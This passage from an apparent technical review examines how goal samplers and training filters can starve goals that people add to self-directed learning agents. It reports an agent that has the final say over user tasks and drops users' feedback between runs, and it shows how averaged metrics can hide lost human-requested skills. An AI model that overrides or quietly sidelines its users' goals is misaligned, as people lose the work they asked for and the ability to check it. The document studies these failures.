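delay = m × N / e,

where N is the number of goals and e is the number of self-evaluations per practice episode. For 20 fresh results on one of the robot's 200 goals, this gives 20 × 200/0.1 = 40,000 episodes. With the four modules in CURIOUS it would be only 800. Filling the 300-test window that CURIOUS uses would take 600,000 episodes with 200 goals.

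Twenty test results are enough to detect a large loss but not a modest one. Suppose the robot raises an alarm if it succeeds 15 times or fewer in 20 tests. If its true success rate were still 95 per cent, it would raise a false alarm about once in 400 sets of tests. It would raise the alarm about 95 per cent of the time if the rate had fallen to 60 per cent, but only 17 per cent of the time if the rate had fallen to 85 per cent.

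More frequent tests of the human-added goals would shorten the delay. If a tenth of all self-evaluations went to those four goals, each would have 20 new results after 8,000 episodes. *MAGELLAN* might also shorten the delay because its estimates generalise between similar goals, though it might miss a loss that affected only one of them.

Slow decay is harder to detect. If success with the cup falls by one percentage point per window of 50 tests, the true absolute progress is 0.01, but chance alone produces a reading of about 0.03 at 95 per cent success. The robot's success rate could fall from 95 to 60 per cent over 3.5 million episodes without ever giving the sampler a clear signal.

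Some samplers also give less weight to drops from a high success rate. Under the reweighting function that OMNI takes from Kanitscheider and colleagues, a fall from 95 to 60 per cent counts as a change of about 0.06, while a rise from 10 to 20 per cent counts as 0.19. A new goal that has improved by 10 points would therefore get more practice than a human-added goal that has lost 35.

Absolute progress is still better than signed progress for keeping old skills, because it at least responds to a large, sudden loss. To protect a particular human-added goal, the robot would also need a record of its past competence, or a minimum level set by the person, and would have to practise until it regained that level.

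### When dropping a mastered goal does no harm

Practice on related goals can preserve a skill that the agent no longer practises directly. Speckmann and Eimer tested this with two grid-world tasks. In Unlock, the agent opens a locked door, and in DoorKey, it uses a key to get through a door and reach a target. They alternated training on one task with training in an empty room, and tested the agent on both tasks. Success on the two tasks rose and fell together, even though the agent trained on only one of them.

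Training on Unlock helped DoorKey more than training on DoorKey helped Unlock. In another pair, learning to go to a door helped somewhat with going to an object, but learning to go to an object had no clear effect on going to a door. Practicing one goal may therefore do little to protect another, even when the two look similar to a person.

In the running example, the robot might still be able to achieve the cup goal without practicing it if it often puts other objects on shelves. Extra practice would then add little, and the sampler should use those episodes for other goals.

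Human-added goals may benefit less from this protection than self-generated ones. People often add a goal because the agent is unlikely to find it alone, so it may resemble few of the goals the agent practises. This is an inference, since none of these experiments compared the two kinds of goal. A designer could test it by copying the agent, training the copy on everything except a mastered human-added goal, and checking at intervals whether it can still do what the person asked.

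## What happens to a human-added goal that the agent cannot yet achieve?

Suppose two of the robot's other human-added goals are to open a jar and to fetch a box from a high shelf. The robot opens the jar in 2 per cent of its attempts, so it could probably learn the skill with more practice. It cannot reach the shelf, and practice will not change that. After ten attempts at each goal, the robot's record will usually show only failures for both. Because neither goal shows progress, the sampler then gives both the floor, 10 episodes in every 10,000.

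### How long a first success takes

If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the first success takes 1/p attempts on average. At 2 per cent that is 50 attempts, which at the floor takes 50,000 episodes. The chance that ten attempts contain no success is

0.98¹⁰ ≈ 0.82,

so in 82 per cent of blocks the jar looks exactly like the shelf. There is also a 36 per cent chance (0.98⁵⁰) that the robot will still not have opened the jar after 50,000 episodes.

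Ruling a goal out takes longer. A person would need to see 149 failures in a row, over about 150,000 episodes, to reject a 2 per cent success rate with 95 per cent confidence. Rejecting a rate of 0.2 per cent would take about 1.5 million episodes. A run of failures of any length shows only that the goal is very hard for the robot at present.

The robot is stuck on the jar because it needs practice to get successes it can learn from, and the sampler supplies extra practice only after a success. Learning to turn taps might make the robot better at opening jars, but the improvement would show up only in the same ten attempts per block. One way out is to rehearse failed proposals, as GANGSTR does.

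A single success can more than double the practice a goal receives. Suppose the robot counts practice attempts as tests, compares two windows of 50 attempts, and has failed with the jar 100 times in a row. One success then gives an absolute learning progress of 1/50, or 0.02. In the noisy pool described earlier, that would raise the jar's practice from 10 to about 25 episodes per block. The increase would last for 100 attempts, while the success passed through both windows. At a 2 per cent success rate, the robot would have an 87 per cent chance of opening the jar again during those attempts.

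### Why it helps to set goals aside

An agent that practiced every goal equally would keep trying the jar, but it would also waste a lot of time on the shelf. Colas and colleagues measured the effect of this wasted effort by adding zero, four or seven impossible modules to the four that CURIOUS usually had. In the added modules, the robot arm had to push cubes that were out of reach. These cubes moved at random, which added noise to the arm's observations. They ran ten trials per condition, compared CURIOUS with an agent that chose modules at random, and measured success only on the four achievable modules.

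When seven of the eleven modules are impossible, the random agent spends 64 per cent of its practice on them. CURIOUS spends only about 25 per cent (0.4 × 7/11) if it makes no progress on them, because it still picks modules at random 40 per cent of the time. The advantage of CURIOUS over the random agent grew with the number of impossible modules. Developers of language models use similar reasoning when they filter out prompts that a model never solves.

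In one CURIOUS run with the four achievable modules, the arm made almost no progress on placing or stacking for the first 35,000 episodes, then learned both. But each module got at least 10 per cent of the episodes, so by then the arm had spent roughly 3,500 or more on each. If the robot tried the jar in only 10 of every 10,000 episodes, it would need 3.5 million episodes to try it as many times. The result is therefore weak evidence that a single human-added goal would survive the same treatment.

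Chance also affects when an agent takes up a hard goal. In five runs that Colas and colleagues show in detail, the arm always learned reaching first and pushing second, but the order of placing and stacking varied. They explain that a few early successes raise a module's learning progress, so the agent practices it more and succeeds more. Two identical robots could therefore start learning to open the jar at very different times.

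### Using evidence from similar goals

A sampler could distinguish the jar from the shelf sooner if it also used results from related goals. *MAGELLAN* does this with a language model. Its agent acts in Little-Zoo, a text-only world where each goal combines an instruction with a list of the objects present. To grow a lion, for example, the agent has to water a seed, feed the plant to a young herbivore and feed the grown herbivore to a baby lion. If the scene contains no water, the goal is impossible.

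The agent is a small language model trained by reinforcement learning. A separately trained copy of the same model reads each goal and predicts the agent's chance of success. This predictor learns from the outcomes of the 5,000 most recent episodes. The system also saves earlier versions of the predictor and measures absolute learning progress as the gap between the current prediction and that of the oldest saved version.

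One predictor covers every goal, so a result on one goal also changes the predictions for similar goals. If the robot had such a predictor and was getting better at turning taps, its predicted success with the jar might rise before it had ever opened the jar. The robot would then register learning progress on the jar and practice it more. The shelf would stay at the floor only if the predictor learned that the shelf is out of reach.

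The main experiment in *MAGELLAN* used 25,000 goals, 80 per cent of them impossible. The hardest goals, which involved growing carnivores, made up only about 0.1 per cent of the total, or a few dozen. Training lasted 500,000 episodes, or 20 per goal if spread evenly, and was repeated with eight random seeds. Among the samplers that had no help from experts, only the one using MAGELLAN's predictor led the agent to at least 90 per cent success on all four kinds of achievable goal. With a sampler that tracked learning progress separately for each goal, the agent never mastered growing carnivores. That sampler mostly chose goals the agent had already met, whereas the one using the predictor moved practice on to herbivores soon after the agent learned to grow plants.

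The agent learned even faster when its sampler used groups defined by experts. The experts had put all the impossible goals into one of five groups, so a random choice among groups would land on an impossible goal a fifth of the time, compared with four-fifths for a random choice among *MAGELLAN*'s individual goals. Knowing which goals are impossible is therefore valuable, and a person who adds a goal may be able to say whether it is achievable.

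### Learnable goals that look impossible

The predictor in *MAGELLAN* grouped some learnable goals with impossible ones, a mistake that matters for human-added goals. When the agent had learned only to grasp objects, the predictor mixed all the herbivore and carnivore goals with the impossible ones. The two groups became mostly separate only after the agent had learned to grow plants. At the end of training, the predictor still grouped a few learnable carnivore goals with the impossible ones, probably because the agent had not fully mastered carnivore goals.

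In another version, the agent and the predictor shared trainable weights. That agent never mastered the carnivore goals, and the predictor classed them as impossible. Predicting failure can help cause it, because a goal that is consistently predicted to fail shows no learning progress and gets little practice.

The predictor may be especially likely to make this mistake on human-added goals that resemble few of the others. It can also make the opposite mistake. On carnivore goals that the agent had not trained on, its predictions of success were off by an average of 30 percentage points, compared with 1 point for grasping. Most of the carnivore error came from predictions that were too high. If the jar looked similar to goals the robot had mastered, the predictor might rate the robot as already competent at it. The robot would then appear to make no progress on the jar, which would stay at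 the floor until enough failed attempts corrected the estimate.

### What happens when goals are new

The nearest evidence on how a newly added goal enters the curriculum comes from *MAGELLAN*, which tested replacing every goal at once. It stopped one training run at ten points, 50,000 episodes apart. At each point, it swapped all the goals for unseen ones of the same kinds, then trained for another 50,000 episodes with each of four samplers, using eight seeds per sampler.

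The results depended on what the agent was learning at the time of the swap. After 50,000 episodes, it had mastered grasping and growing plants and was making no progress on anything else. The predictor had no progress to carry over to the new goals, so it gave no advantage. The sampler with expert groups found the next learnable goals sooner because it spent less time exploring impossible ones.

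After 150,000 episodes, the agent was in the middle of learning to grow carnivores. This time the predictor classed the new carnivore goals as similar, and the agent continued learning with little interruption. With the predictor, it did about as well as with the expert groups, and better than with even sampling or separate tracking. In later tests, when the agent had mastered almost everything, success dropped with even sampling and separate tracking and did not recover within 50,000 episodes, but it stayed high with the predictor and the expert groups.

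This suggests that a person should add a goal while the agent is improving at something similar. If the robot is learning to turn taps, a predictor could immediately predict progress on the jar too. If it is learning nothing related, it will try the jar only through random exploration. The tests support this only indirectly, because the new goals were of familiar kinds and did not compete with an established pool. The agent might be less likely to practise a few unfamiliar goals added to 196 others.

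### Telling the agent what to learn first

A person may also know which skills a goal depends on. *Mastering Rate based Curriculum Learning* (Willems, Lahlou and Bengio, 2020) presents a sampler that uses this knowledge. It addresses two faults of learning-progress samplers that also affect CURIOUS: they choose easy and hard tasks equally often before any success, and they keep choosing tasks the learner has almost mastered.

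Willems and colleagues show both faults in one training run with three tasks in a small grid world: opening a locked door, picking up a box behind a locked door, and picking up the box when a ball also blocks the door. Before the agent had learned to open the door, 66 per cent of its training went to the two harder tasks. Around step 500,000, it had learned the first two tasks, but they still took up 90 per cent of its training. Only 10 per cent went to the hardest task, although the agent had by then learned the earlier steps of that task.

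Their alternative gives each task the score

L^p × [δ(1 − M) + (1 − δ)|LP|] × (1 − S).

M is the mastering rate, the learner's recent average reward on the task, rescaled so that 0 is the worst known result and 1 is the best. L is the lowest mastering rate among the task's prerequisites, and S is the lowest among the tasks that come directly after it. |LP| is absolute learning progress, scaled so that the largest value is 1. The sampler then passes some of each task's score to neighbouring tasks in the order, so the learner keeps practising easier tasks early on.

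Willems and colleagues set p to 6 and δ to 0.6. If the robot had half mastered the skills needed for the jar, L^p would be only 0.5⁶, or about 0.016. At 90 per cent mastery, it would be 0.53. Once the robot had fully mastered those skills, the jar would score 0.6 even if the robot had never opened it, provided no later task depended on it, so the jar could get more practice without a lucky success.

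In a series of six tasks about fetching a ball from a locked room, Willems and colleagues trained ten agents with each method. With learning progress, the median reward on the three hardest tasks was still near zero after 10 million steps. With mastering rate, at least three-quarters of the agents scored above 0.8 after 6 million steps, out of a best possible average of around 0.9.

The method depends on a person to put the tasks in order, and all the tasks in these tests were achievable. The method would handle the shelf badly because, once the robot had mastered the skills the shelf seemed to require, that goal would keep its score of 0.6 indefinitely while the scores of mastered goals fell towards zero. Besides prerequisites, which can show when practice is worth starting, the robot would need a rule for when to stop.

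### Training towards a chosen goal

Pappalardo and colleagues got information about prerequisites from a language model instead of a person. Before training began, they asked the model two kinds of question about the 256 Craftax goals described earlier: whether learning one goal would help the agent with another, and which goals the agent should be able to achieve before direct practice on a given goal was likely to help. They asked about every goal five times, with the goals in a different order each time, and combined the answers.

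The answers to the first question give each goal a downstream value, which is high if learning it should help with goals that matter and that the agent has not yet mastered. The sampler then scores each goal in proportion to

√|LP| × (importance + downstream value),

after putting the two terms in the brackets on a comparable scale. If a person wanted the agent to collect 64 pieces of wood, progress on collecting 32 would now earn practice because it leads towards that target.

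The answers to the second question give a feasibility score, which is a weighted average of the agent's current success rates on the goals that the model named. If the model had named only the 32-wood goal and the agent succeeded at it 60 per cent of the time, the 64-wood goal would have a feasibility of 0.6, even if the agent had never achieved it. The sampler used this score only for goals with a success rate of 5 per cent or less. It made 80 per cent of its choices by learning-progress score, 10 per cent by feasibility and 10 per cent by even sampling.

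Pappalardo and colleagues tested the method on chosen targets. In each experiment, only one goal counted towards the objective, and the agent could practise the other 255 on the way to it. They reserved four of every 64 choices for the target, so even a sampler that ignored the target would give it 6.25 per cent of training. They also trained agents on the target alone. The table gives average success on the target after about 1.5 billion steps, over five training runs per method.

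| Target | Learning progress with both estimates | Learning progress alone | Target alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach the dungeon | 44% | 2% | 0% |
| Have 64 wood | 17% | 0% | 0% |
| Place a furnace | 79% | 0% | 0% |

On a fourth target, defeating a skeleton, both learning-progress samplers finished at a similar level, but the one using the language model's estimates reached it faster. Training on the skeleton alone again ended with no success.

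More direct practice would not have been enough for the agents to achieve these goals. The training set-up implies that the fixed choices gave each target at least 23,000 attempts, and that agents trained on the target alone made at least 368,000. The robot would need 23 million episodes to try the jar 23,000 times at the floor. For a goal as far from the agent's current skills as the furnace, a person may help more by making sure the agent practises the intermediate steps.

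Separate tests of each estimate support the same conclusion. No method without downstream value had any success on the wood or furnace targets by the end of training. In one run without downstream value, the feasibility score correctly increased practice on collecting 64 wood once the agent could collect 32, but the agent still did not learn to collect 64. Adding feasibility to downstream value made gains come earlier on three targets but later on the furnace.

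The comparison with ordinary learning progress was somewhat uneven, because a sampler that puts all importance on the target has no basis for choosing among intermediate goals. Pappalardo and colleagues repeated the test with half the importance on the target and half spread over the other goals. Learning progress alone did worse on the dungeon than before and still failed on wood and the furnace, but the full method also lost much of its success on wood and the furnace. When all 256 goals were equally important, the full method's advantage for the standard agent had disappeared by the end of training.

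The robot's four human-added goals would be in a similar position if importance were shared among them and 196 others. To get most of the benefit, the person would probably have to mark the four as far more important than the rest, so that the sampler favoured the steps leading to them.

The choice of targets probably made the results look better than they would for an arbitrary human-added goal. Pappalardo and colleagues picked candidates that seemed learnable, kept only those on which at least one method had some success in a first run, and included that run in the results. They dropped two goals, seeing an orc soldier and obtaining a stone sword, because every method failed. The language model also had no option to label a goal impossible. It could only label the goal learnable from scratch or list other goals to learn first, so even the shelf goal would look ready for practice once the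 robot had mastered the listed goals.

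## How fast do self-generated goals crowd out a few human ones?

A human-added goal can get less practice even if the robot has neither mastered it nor stalled on it. Suppose the robot is still learning to fold a towel, a human-added goal. It also keeps inventing new goals, which compete for the same practice episodes, so towel folding gets a smaller share of them as the number of goals grows.

### Dilution under equal sampling

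The simplest case is a sampler that gives every goal the same probability. If k of the N(t) goals in the pool after t episodes are human-added, their joint share of practice is

k / N(t).

Each single goal gets 1/N(t). If the pool starts with N₀ goals and the robot adds c new ones per episode, then N(t) = N₀ + ct. Adding up a goal's share over all the episodes so far gives its expected number of attempts:

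(1/c) × ln(1 + ct/N₀).

The logarithm never stops rising, but its growth keeps slowing. The table uses N₀ = 200 and an illustrative c = 0.1, or one new goal every ten episodes. The last column is for a stalled goal that gets only its share of the exploration floor, with ε = 0.2.

| Episodes | Goals in the pool | Attempts per goal if the pool stays at 200 | Attempts per goal as the pool grows | Attempts at the floor as the pool grows |
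|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1,200 | 50 | 18 | 4 |
| 100,000 | 10,200 | 500 | 39 | 8 |
| 1,000,000 | 100,200 | 5,000 | 62 | 12 |

Pool growth most delays goals that need many attempts, such as the jar, which takes an average of 50 attempts before a first success. At the floor, those attempts take 50,000 episodes in a fixed pool, but about 144 trillion if the pool grows at the rate in the table. Even with equal sampling, they take about 295,000 episodes in the growing pool, compared with 10,000 in a fixed one.

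If the pool grows faster than this, practice can stop altogether. Suppose it grows quadratically, as N₀ + at². The expected number of attempts at a goal, over unlimited training, is then finite:

π / (2√(aN₀)).

With a = 0.00001, the pool again reaches 1,200 goals after 10,000 episodes. By then the robot has tried to fold the towel about 26 times, and it can expect only about nine more tries, however long it trains. A pool could grow this way for a while if the robot learned verbs and object names at a steady rate and made a goal from every verb-object pair.

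### Dilution under learning progress and novelty

A learning-progress sampler gives some protection because impossible goals get only the floor, but learnable goals compete more strongly. Suppose the towel is one of 20 goals that are each improving with |LP| = 0.2, and the robot records no progress on the other 180. The towel gets 410 episodes per block. If the robot then adds 100 goals that improve just as fast, Σ|LP| rises from 4 to 24 and the towel's practice falls to about 73 episodes. The robot's recorded progress on the towel is still 0.2 at this point, but it would probably soon change with so much less practice.

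*OMNI* comes closest to an experimental test of this. Its agent played Crafter, a two-dimensional game of gathering and crafting. To 15 tasks they considered interesting, the researchers added 90 "boring" ones, such as collecting two, three or four pieces of wood instead of one, and 1,023 that counted as failures whatever the agent did. The interesting tasks made up 1.3 per cent of the pool, close to the robot's 2 per cent. The table gives the median number of tasks on which agents succeeded at least 20 per cent of the time, over ten training runs per sampler.

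| Sampler | Interesting or boring tasks learned (of 105) | Interesting tasks learned (of 15) |
|---|---|---|
| Even sampling | 4 | 3 |
| Learning progress | 55 | 9 |
| Learning progress with a filter for boring tasks | 82 | 14 |

Choosing tasks by learning progress steered agents away from the impossible tasks but not the boring ones, which were easy to improve at. A language model filtered the tasks by judging which ones people would find interesting, given what the agent could already do. The sampler multiplied the weight of all the others by 0.001, which left far more practice for the interesting ones. The agents then learned more of both the interesting and the boring tasks, so the many boring near-copies had been holding back learning in general.

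This pool stayed the same size, and nobody added the interesting tasks partway through training. The result therefore shows that many learnable goals can take practice from a few valued ones, but not how fast this would happen as a pool grew. A filter of this kind could also work against a goal that a person added. If the language model classified folding a towel as a dull variation on folding a cloth, that task's weight would fall by a factor of 1,000.

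Novelty-based samplers favour the agent's newest goals. Suppose the robot has visited each of its 200 goals 50 times and then adds 100 new ones, each with a starting count of 1. Under the 1/n rule, the new goals initially get 96 per cent of practice. Their advantage fades as their counts rise, but by then the robot may have generated another batch. A goal that a person has just added has the same advantage and loses it in the same way.

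### How agents enlarge their pools

How much dilution matters in practice depends on how many goals an agent generates. IMAGINE, from 2020, generated a modest number by swapping words. It treated two words as interchangeable if they were the only difference between two sentences it knew, such as "grasp red lion" and "grow red lion". Because the vocabulary was small, recombining the 192 goals the partner could describe produced only 136 more.

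Colas and colleagues write that the agent sampled "with equal probability" from the described and the imagined goals. This may mean that each set got half of the practice, however many goals the agent imagined. It may instead mean that every goal was equally likely to be chosen, which would give the described goals 59 per cent. Either way, the described goals lost less practice than they would in an unlimited pool, and the agents still succeeded at them about 95 per cent of the time.

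Language models can keep generating goals for much longer. In a second *OMNI* experiment, in a simulated kitchen, GPT-4 read lists of what the agent could and could not yet do, then proposed new tasks and wrote code to check whether the agent had completed them. Each proposed task joined a growing pool, and a sampler chose tasks from the pool based on learning progress. Agents trained this way learned more tasks than agents whose pools grew at the same rate with random tasks. The experiment had no human-added tasks that the new ones could displace.

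More recent agents write their own plans and notes. *Is this machine playing?* left 13 coding agents on a simulated island for 30 hours each with no assigned task. Their memory files grew roughly linearly, and they rarely deleted anything from them. The files held techniques and records of past events, so they are only a rough guide to how a goal pool would grow. Still, their growth is closer to the linear case than the fixed one. From the fifteenth hour, one agent laid out a different pattern on the ground every hour, including a star, an octagon and several constellations.

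Fifteen patterns may amount to only one or two skills. *R-Diverse* (2026), a paper on language models that write their own training questions, describes this as an illusion of diversity. Questions can differ in wording but require the same reasoning, and a model that avoids repetition within each batch can still repeat old types of question in later batches. A sampler that counts goals would still give 15 near-copies 15 shares of practice, so a human-added goal can lose most of its share to goals that teach the agent very little.

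### Do goals derived from human ones extend human influence?

Some of the goals that crowd out a person's goal may be descended from it. Suppose the robot makes each new goal by varying a randomly chosen goal from its pool. The four human-added goals shrink towards nothing as a share of the pool, but they and their descendants together keep an average share of 2 per cent, because they produce variations in proportion to their number. After 10,000 episodes at the earlier growth rate, the pool would hold an average of 24 of these goals, including the four originals. Their share would vary between robots, with a standard deviation of up to about 1 percentage point.

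Whether this counts as lasting influence depends on how much the robot learns from the variations about what the person wanted. In IMAGINE, agents learned a lot from the goals they imagined, averaging 76 per cent success on goals the partner had never described, compared with 51 per cent for agents without imagination. The improvement was still significant when agents could imagine only half as many goals, so much of the benefit did not require the full number.

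The quality of the derived goals mattered more. When Colas and colleagues reduced the share of imagined goals that were achievable from 45 to 30 per cent, the agents no longer did significantly better than agents without imagination. They were also less likely than those agents to carry out the interactions that the partner had described, apparently because they spent time on meaningless goals built from the partner's own words.

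A designer can sample from the human examples each time the system generates a goal, so that their influence doesn't have to pass down through earlier generated goals. Yu, Liang and colleagues (2025) did this in *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision*, using two copies of a language model, one that wrote questions and one that learned to answer them. Before writing each question, the first copy was shown between zero and five examples drawn at random from a small human-labelled set. The number of generated questions could therefore grow without making human examples rarer in the prompts.

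The larger model, with 8 billion parameters, averaged 53.7 on nine tests of mathematics and general reasoning when it trained without human examples. It averaged 56.7 with about 11,600 human examples, slightly above the 56.0 of a model trained on the full set of 232,000. The smaller model averaged 50.7 with the guided method, well below the 54.3 with full human supervision.

The human examples also went directly into the second copy's training, with extra weight to prevent forgetting, so the scores do not show how much of the gain came from the derived questions. The scores also measure general reasoning, whereas a person who adds a goal usually wants the agent to be able to do that particular thing.

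In *PEPA* (2026), a user shapes a physical agent's goals only by describing its personality, such as a relaxed companion that prefers resting but responds warmly to people. A language model then sets one overarching goal and a new list of goals for each day, checking the day's events against the description. Because the model consults the description each time, the description's influence need not fade as daily goals accumulate. But the user cannot be sure that any particular task will ever appear on the list.

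### When a language model chooses among goals

Goals can also go unpractised in a very small pool if the agent chooses narrowly. *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (Molinaro, August and colleagues, 2026) compared the choices of 175 people with those of five language models, each run 50 times. The task was a game with six goals, each a potion made by combining two or four ingredients in the right order. After a short practice phase, the player had 144 free choices of which potion to attempt. A surprise test then covered all six potions equally.

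The table gives averages. Goal entropy measures how evenly a player spread its choices, from 0 if it chose only one goal to about 1.79 if it chose all six equally often.

| Player | Goal entropy | Chose the same goal again | Success on chosen goals | Success on all six in the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 1.67 | 54% | 40% | 64% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.51 | 53% | 70% | 99% |
| GPT-5 | 0.12 | 93% | 87% | 22% |
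| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.12 | 93% | 7% | 16% |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.20 | 94% | 68% | 19% |
| Centaur | 1.41 | 35% | 26% | 17% |

GPT-5 typically found one recipe and kept making that potion. Its median test score was 17 per cent, the score a player would get by knowing one recipe out of six. It chose the easier, two-ingredient potions 93 per cent of the time, compared with 61 per cent for people. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the exception, learning almost every recipe and choosing goals much as people did. Centaur, a model trained on data from psychology experiments, spread its choices widely but learned little.

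Asking GPT-5 to reason step by step raised its test score to 32 per cent, but GPT-5 then spread its choices even less. Molinaro and colleagues got similar results when they changed the game's story and when they let the newer GPT-5.4 play on the same screen as people. However, most of the models were from 2025, they all played one simple game, and none of the six goals was human-added.

If the choices had been spread evenly, each potion would have been chosen 24 times out of 144, so the size of the pool does not explain the neglect. If a model like GPT-5 chose the robot's goals, it might keep choosing one that the robot could already achieve and ignore the other 199. A person's goal would be chosen often if it were that one.

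In other agents, human input never reaches the pool. The agent in *LLM Agents Beyond Utility* runs on Qwen3-4B, a small language model, and has the final say over any task a user gives it. It reliably carried out detailed instructions within a single run. Between runs, it remembered only what it had chosen to write to a file. When users asked it to favour more novel tasks, it adjusted its choices in the next run but did not save the feedback, so the effect soon disappeared.

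When it chose its own tasks, the same agent wrote a calculator, a password generator, a palindrome checker and several programs to test for square numbers, all common exercises in the text that language models learn from. It sometimes repeated a task because it had not recorded finishing it. The study is qualitative and does not report how often any of this happened. Its agent was also much weaker than the ones on the island, which kept extensive notes. Better note-taking might stop an agent from losing a person's request, but the agent would still have to choose between that request and everything else it had written down.

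### How averages hide the loss

An agent's average success over all its goals can hide crowding, just as it can hide forgetting. If the robot's success on its four human-added goals fell from 100 per cent to zero, the average over 200 equally weighted goals would drop by only 2 percentage points. An average gain of about 2 points on the other 196 would offset that drop. In IMAGINE, success on the described goals had a standard deviation of 5 points between training runs, so a 2-point drop could easily be mistaken for random variation. With 1,200 goals in the pool, the same loss would lower the average by a third of a point.

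An average over practice episodes can hide even more, because it leaves out any goal the agent has stopped choosing. GPT-5's 87 per cent success during the potion game was such an average, and only the test on all six potions revealed the gap. *OMNI* avoided this problem in Crafter by also reporting results for the 15 interesting tasks alone. A person could likewise report results separately for the four human-added goals, including any the robot no longer practises.

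## What does task filtering in language-model training show about dropped goals?

Developers who train language models on problems with checkable answers often leave out problems that the model always or never solves. This pass-rate filter works much like a learning-progress sampler, which rarely picks goals that the robot has mastered or that are impossible.

The comparison is loose because the problems come from datasets, not from the model itself or a person's special request. Developers usually filter to save computing time. They want a model that reasons well in general, so they lose little if it forgets one training problem while getting better at new ones, but a person who asks the robot to put a cup on a shelf wants that particular skill. Even so, the filters show how soon different rules exclude a problem and whether the problem can return if the model gets worse at it.

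### Why unanimous answers teach the model nothing

In the training methods discussed here, the model writes a group of G answers to each prompt, and a program marks them. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a widely used method, then gives each answer an advantage:

A_i = (r_i − mean(r)) / std(r),

where r_i is the answer's reward, and the mean and standard deviation cover the whole group. The update makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative advantage less likely. If 15 of 16 answers are right, each right answer gets an advantage of about 0.26 and the wrong one gets about −3.9. If all 16 are right or all are wrong, every advantage is zero, so the prompt has no effect on the update.

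*DAPO* (2025) reports that as a model improves, it answers more prompts correctly every time, so a batch of fixed size contains fewer prompts it can learn from. The DAPO filter discards every prompt whose answers are all right or all wrong, and keeps sampling until the batch holds 512 prompts with mixed results. The researchers added the filter after four other changes to the training of a model with 32 billion parameters. It raised the model's score on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, from 42 to 50 per cent, the largest gain from any of the five changes.

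Excluding a mastered prompt does not directly harm the model's performance on it, but the filter replaces it with another prompt, and training on the replacement could add to forgetting. The AIME scores cannot show whether this happens because they do not measure success on the excluded training prompts.

### How often a mastered prompt still passes

A prompt passes the filter unless all G answers turn out alike. By the formula from *Goldilocks RL*, its chance of passing at success rate p is therefore

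1 − pᴳ − (1 − p)ᴳ.

The table gives this chance for groups of 8 and 16 answers.

| Success rate | Chance of passing, G = 8 | Chance of passing, G = 16 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 99% | Almost 100% |
| 80% | 83% | 97% |
| 95% | 34% | 56% |
| 99% | 7.7% | 15% |
| 99.9% | 0.8% | 1.6% |

The formula is symmetrical, so a prompt the model solves 1 per cent of the time passes the filter as often as one it solves 99 per cent of the time.

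This filter excludes a prompt only temporarily, because the prompt stays in the dataset and the model tries it again each time it comes up. If the model's success rate on the prompt slips from 99 to 95 per cent, the chance that the prompt passes the filter with 16 answers rises from 15 to 56 per cent. At 80 per cent success, the prompt almost always passes.

Unlike absolute learning progress, the filter responds to the level of success. If the robot's success with the cup fell to 60 per cent and stayed there, the cup would keep qualifying for practice. The 80 goals stuck at half success would also qualify, so the filter would keep the cup from being dropped but would not direct practice to goals on which the robot can improve.

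The model still has to encounter a prompt again before training on that prompt can resume. The *DAPO* dataset has about 17,000 prompts, and each round uses at least 512, so a full pass takes at most about 33 rounds. In the experiment by Qin and colleagues, longer delays before review reduced retention, so a model could plausibly lose some skill between encounters with a prompt.

### Whether an excluded problem can return

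Some filters remove problems permanently. Zhang and Stratos (2026), in *ReNCE*, trained a 4-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems, using eight answers per prompt. Each batch contained only prompts on which at least half the answers were wrong. If more than 80 per cent of the answers (seven or eight) were right, they classed the prompt as mastered and never used it again. They did this to save computing time and concentrate training on prompts the model could still learn from.

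Seven right answers out of eight are weak evidence of mastery. A model with a true success rate of 60 per cent would get seven or eight right about 11 per cent of the time. If the prompt came up five times and the model's success rate stayed the same, the chance of permanent removal would be 43 per cent.

The algorithm as printed could also remove prompts that the model cannot solve, because it measures the share of answers that earned the highest reward in their group, not the share that were correct. If all eight answers are wrong and earn the same reward, that share is 100 per cent, and the rule would class the prompt as mastered. Zhang and Stratos write that prompts that are too difficult early on can return later, so they probably did not intend this, and their code may handle the case differently. A designer who used the printed rule for the robot could permanently remove the jar it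 has almost never opened.

Zhang and Stratos's model averaged 63.0 per cent on six mathematics tests, compared with 61.8 for the DAPO method, a small gap given the variation between repeated tests. Permanently removing prompts caused no obvious harm, but Zhang and Stratos did not test its effect separately or measure success on the removed prompts. Training lasted only 50 rounds of answers, so the model had little time to forget.

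In *Nemotron-Cascade*, Wang, Lee and colleagues (2025) return some excluded problems to training. During the mathematics stage, they remove problems with a success rate of 0 or 100 per cent after each pass through the dataset. They then return the hard problems (0 per cent) with a probability of 10 per cent, because the model may since have learned to solve them, and the easy ones (100 per cent) with a probability of 1 per cent, because the model "may forget how to solve them".

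If these probabilities apply independently after every pass, an easy problem has only about a 10 per cent chance of returning within ten passes, compared with 65 per cent for a hard one. The mathematics stage probably included few passes. With 128 problems per batch, the first pass would take more than 100 steps, and the whole stage lasted roughly 300 to 600 steps for the models with 8 billion parameters. Most excluded easy problems therefore probably never came back. The rule kept a small sample of old problems in training but did little to keep any particular one there.

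Wang and colleagues report that filtering this way made the model's accuracy much more stable, especially late in training. They cite forgetting as a reason for the 1 per cent rule, but that stability does not measure how well the model retained the excluded problems.

The table compares the three policies.

| Policy | When a problem leaves | How it returns | What happens if the model forgets it |
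|---|---|---|---|
| *DAPO* | All 16 answers are right or all are wrong | It comes up again and gets mixed answers | Training resumes after the next mixed result |
| Zhang and Stratos | At least 7 of 8 answers are right | It never returns | The model neither practises it nor tries it again |
| Wang and colleagues | All 8 answers are right or all are wrong | By chance: 1% for easy problems, 10% for hard ones | Training resumes only if the problem happens to return |

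The first policy takes more computation because the model has to answer excluded prompts again to check whether they now qualify. The other two policies avoid most of that work, but the extra answers would also reveal forgetting. For the robot, 16 attempts at each of 200 goals would take 3,200 episodes, almost a third of a block. Testing only the four human-added goals would take 64 episodes.

### Forgetting across whole subjects

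The evidence is better on how well a model retains a whole subject when training moves to another. Wang and colleagues trained their models on one kind of task at a time, first human preferences, then instruction following, mathematics, programming and software engineering. They argue that reinforcement learning resists forgetting because the model generates its own answers, so it keeps using old behaviour that still earns rewards.

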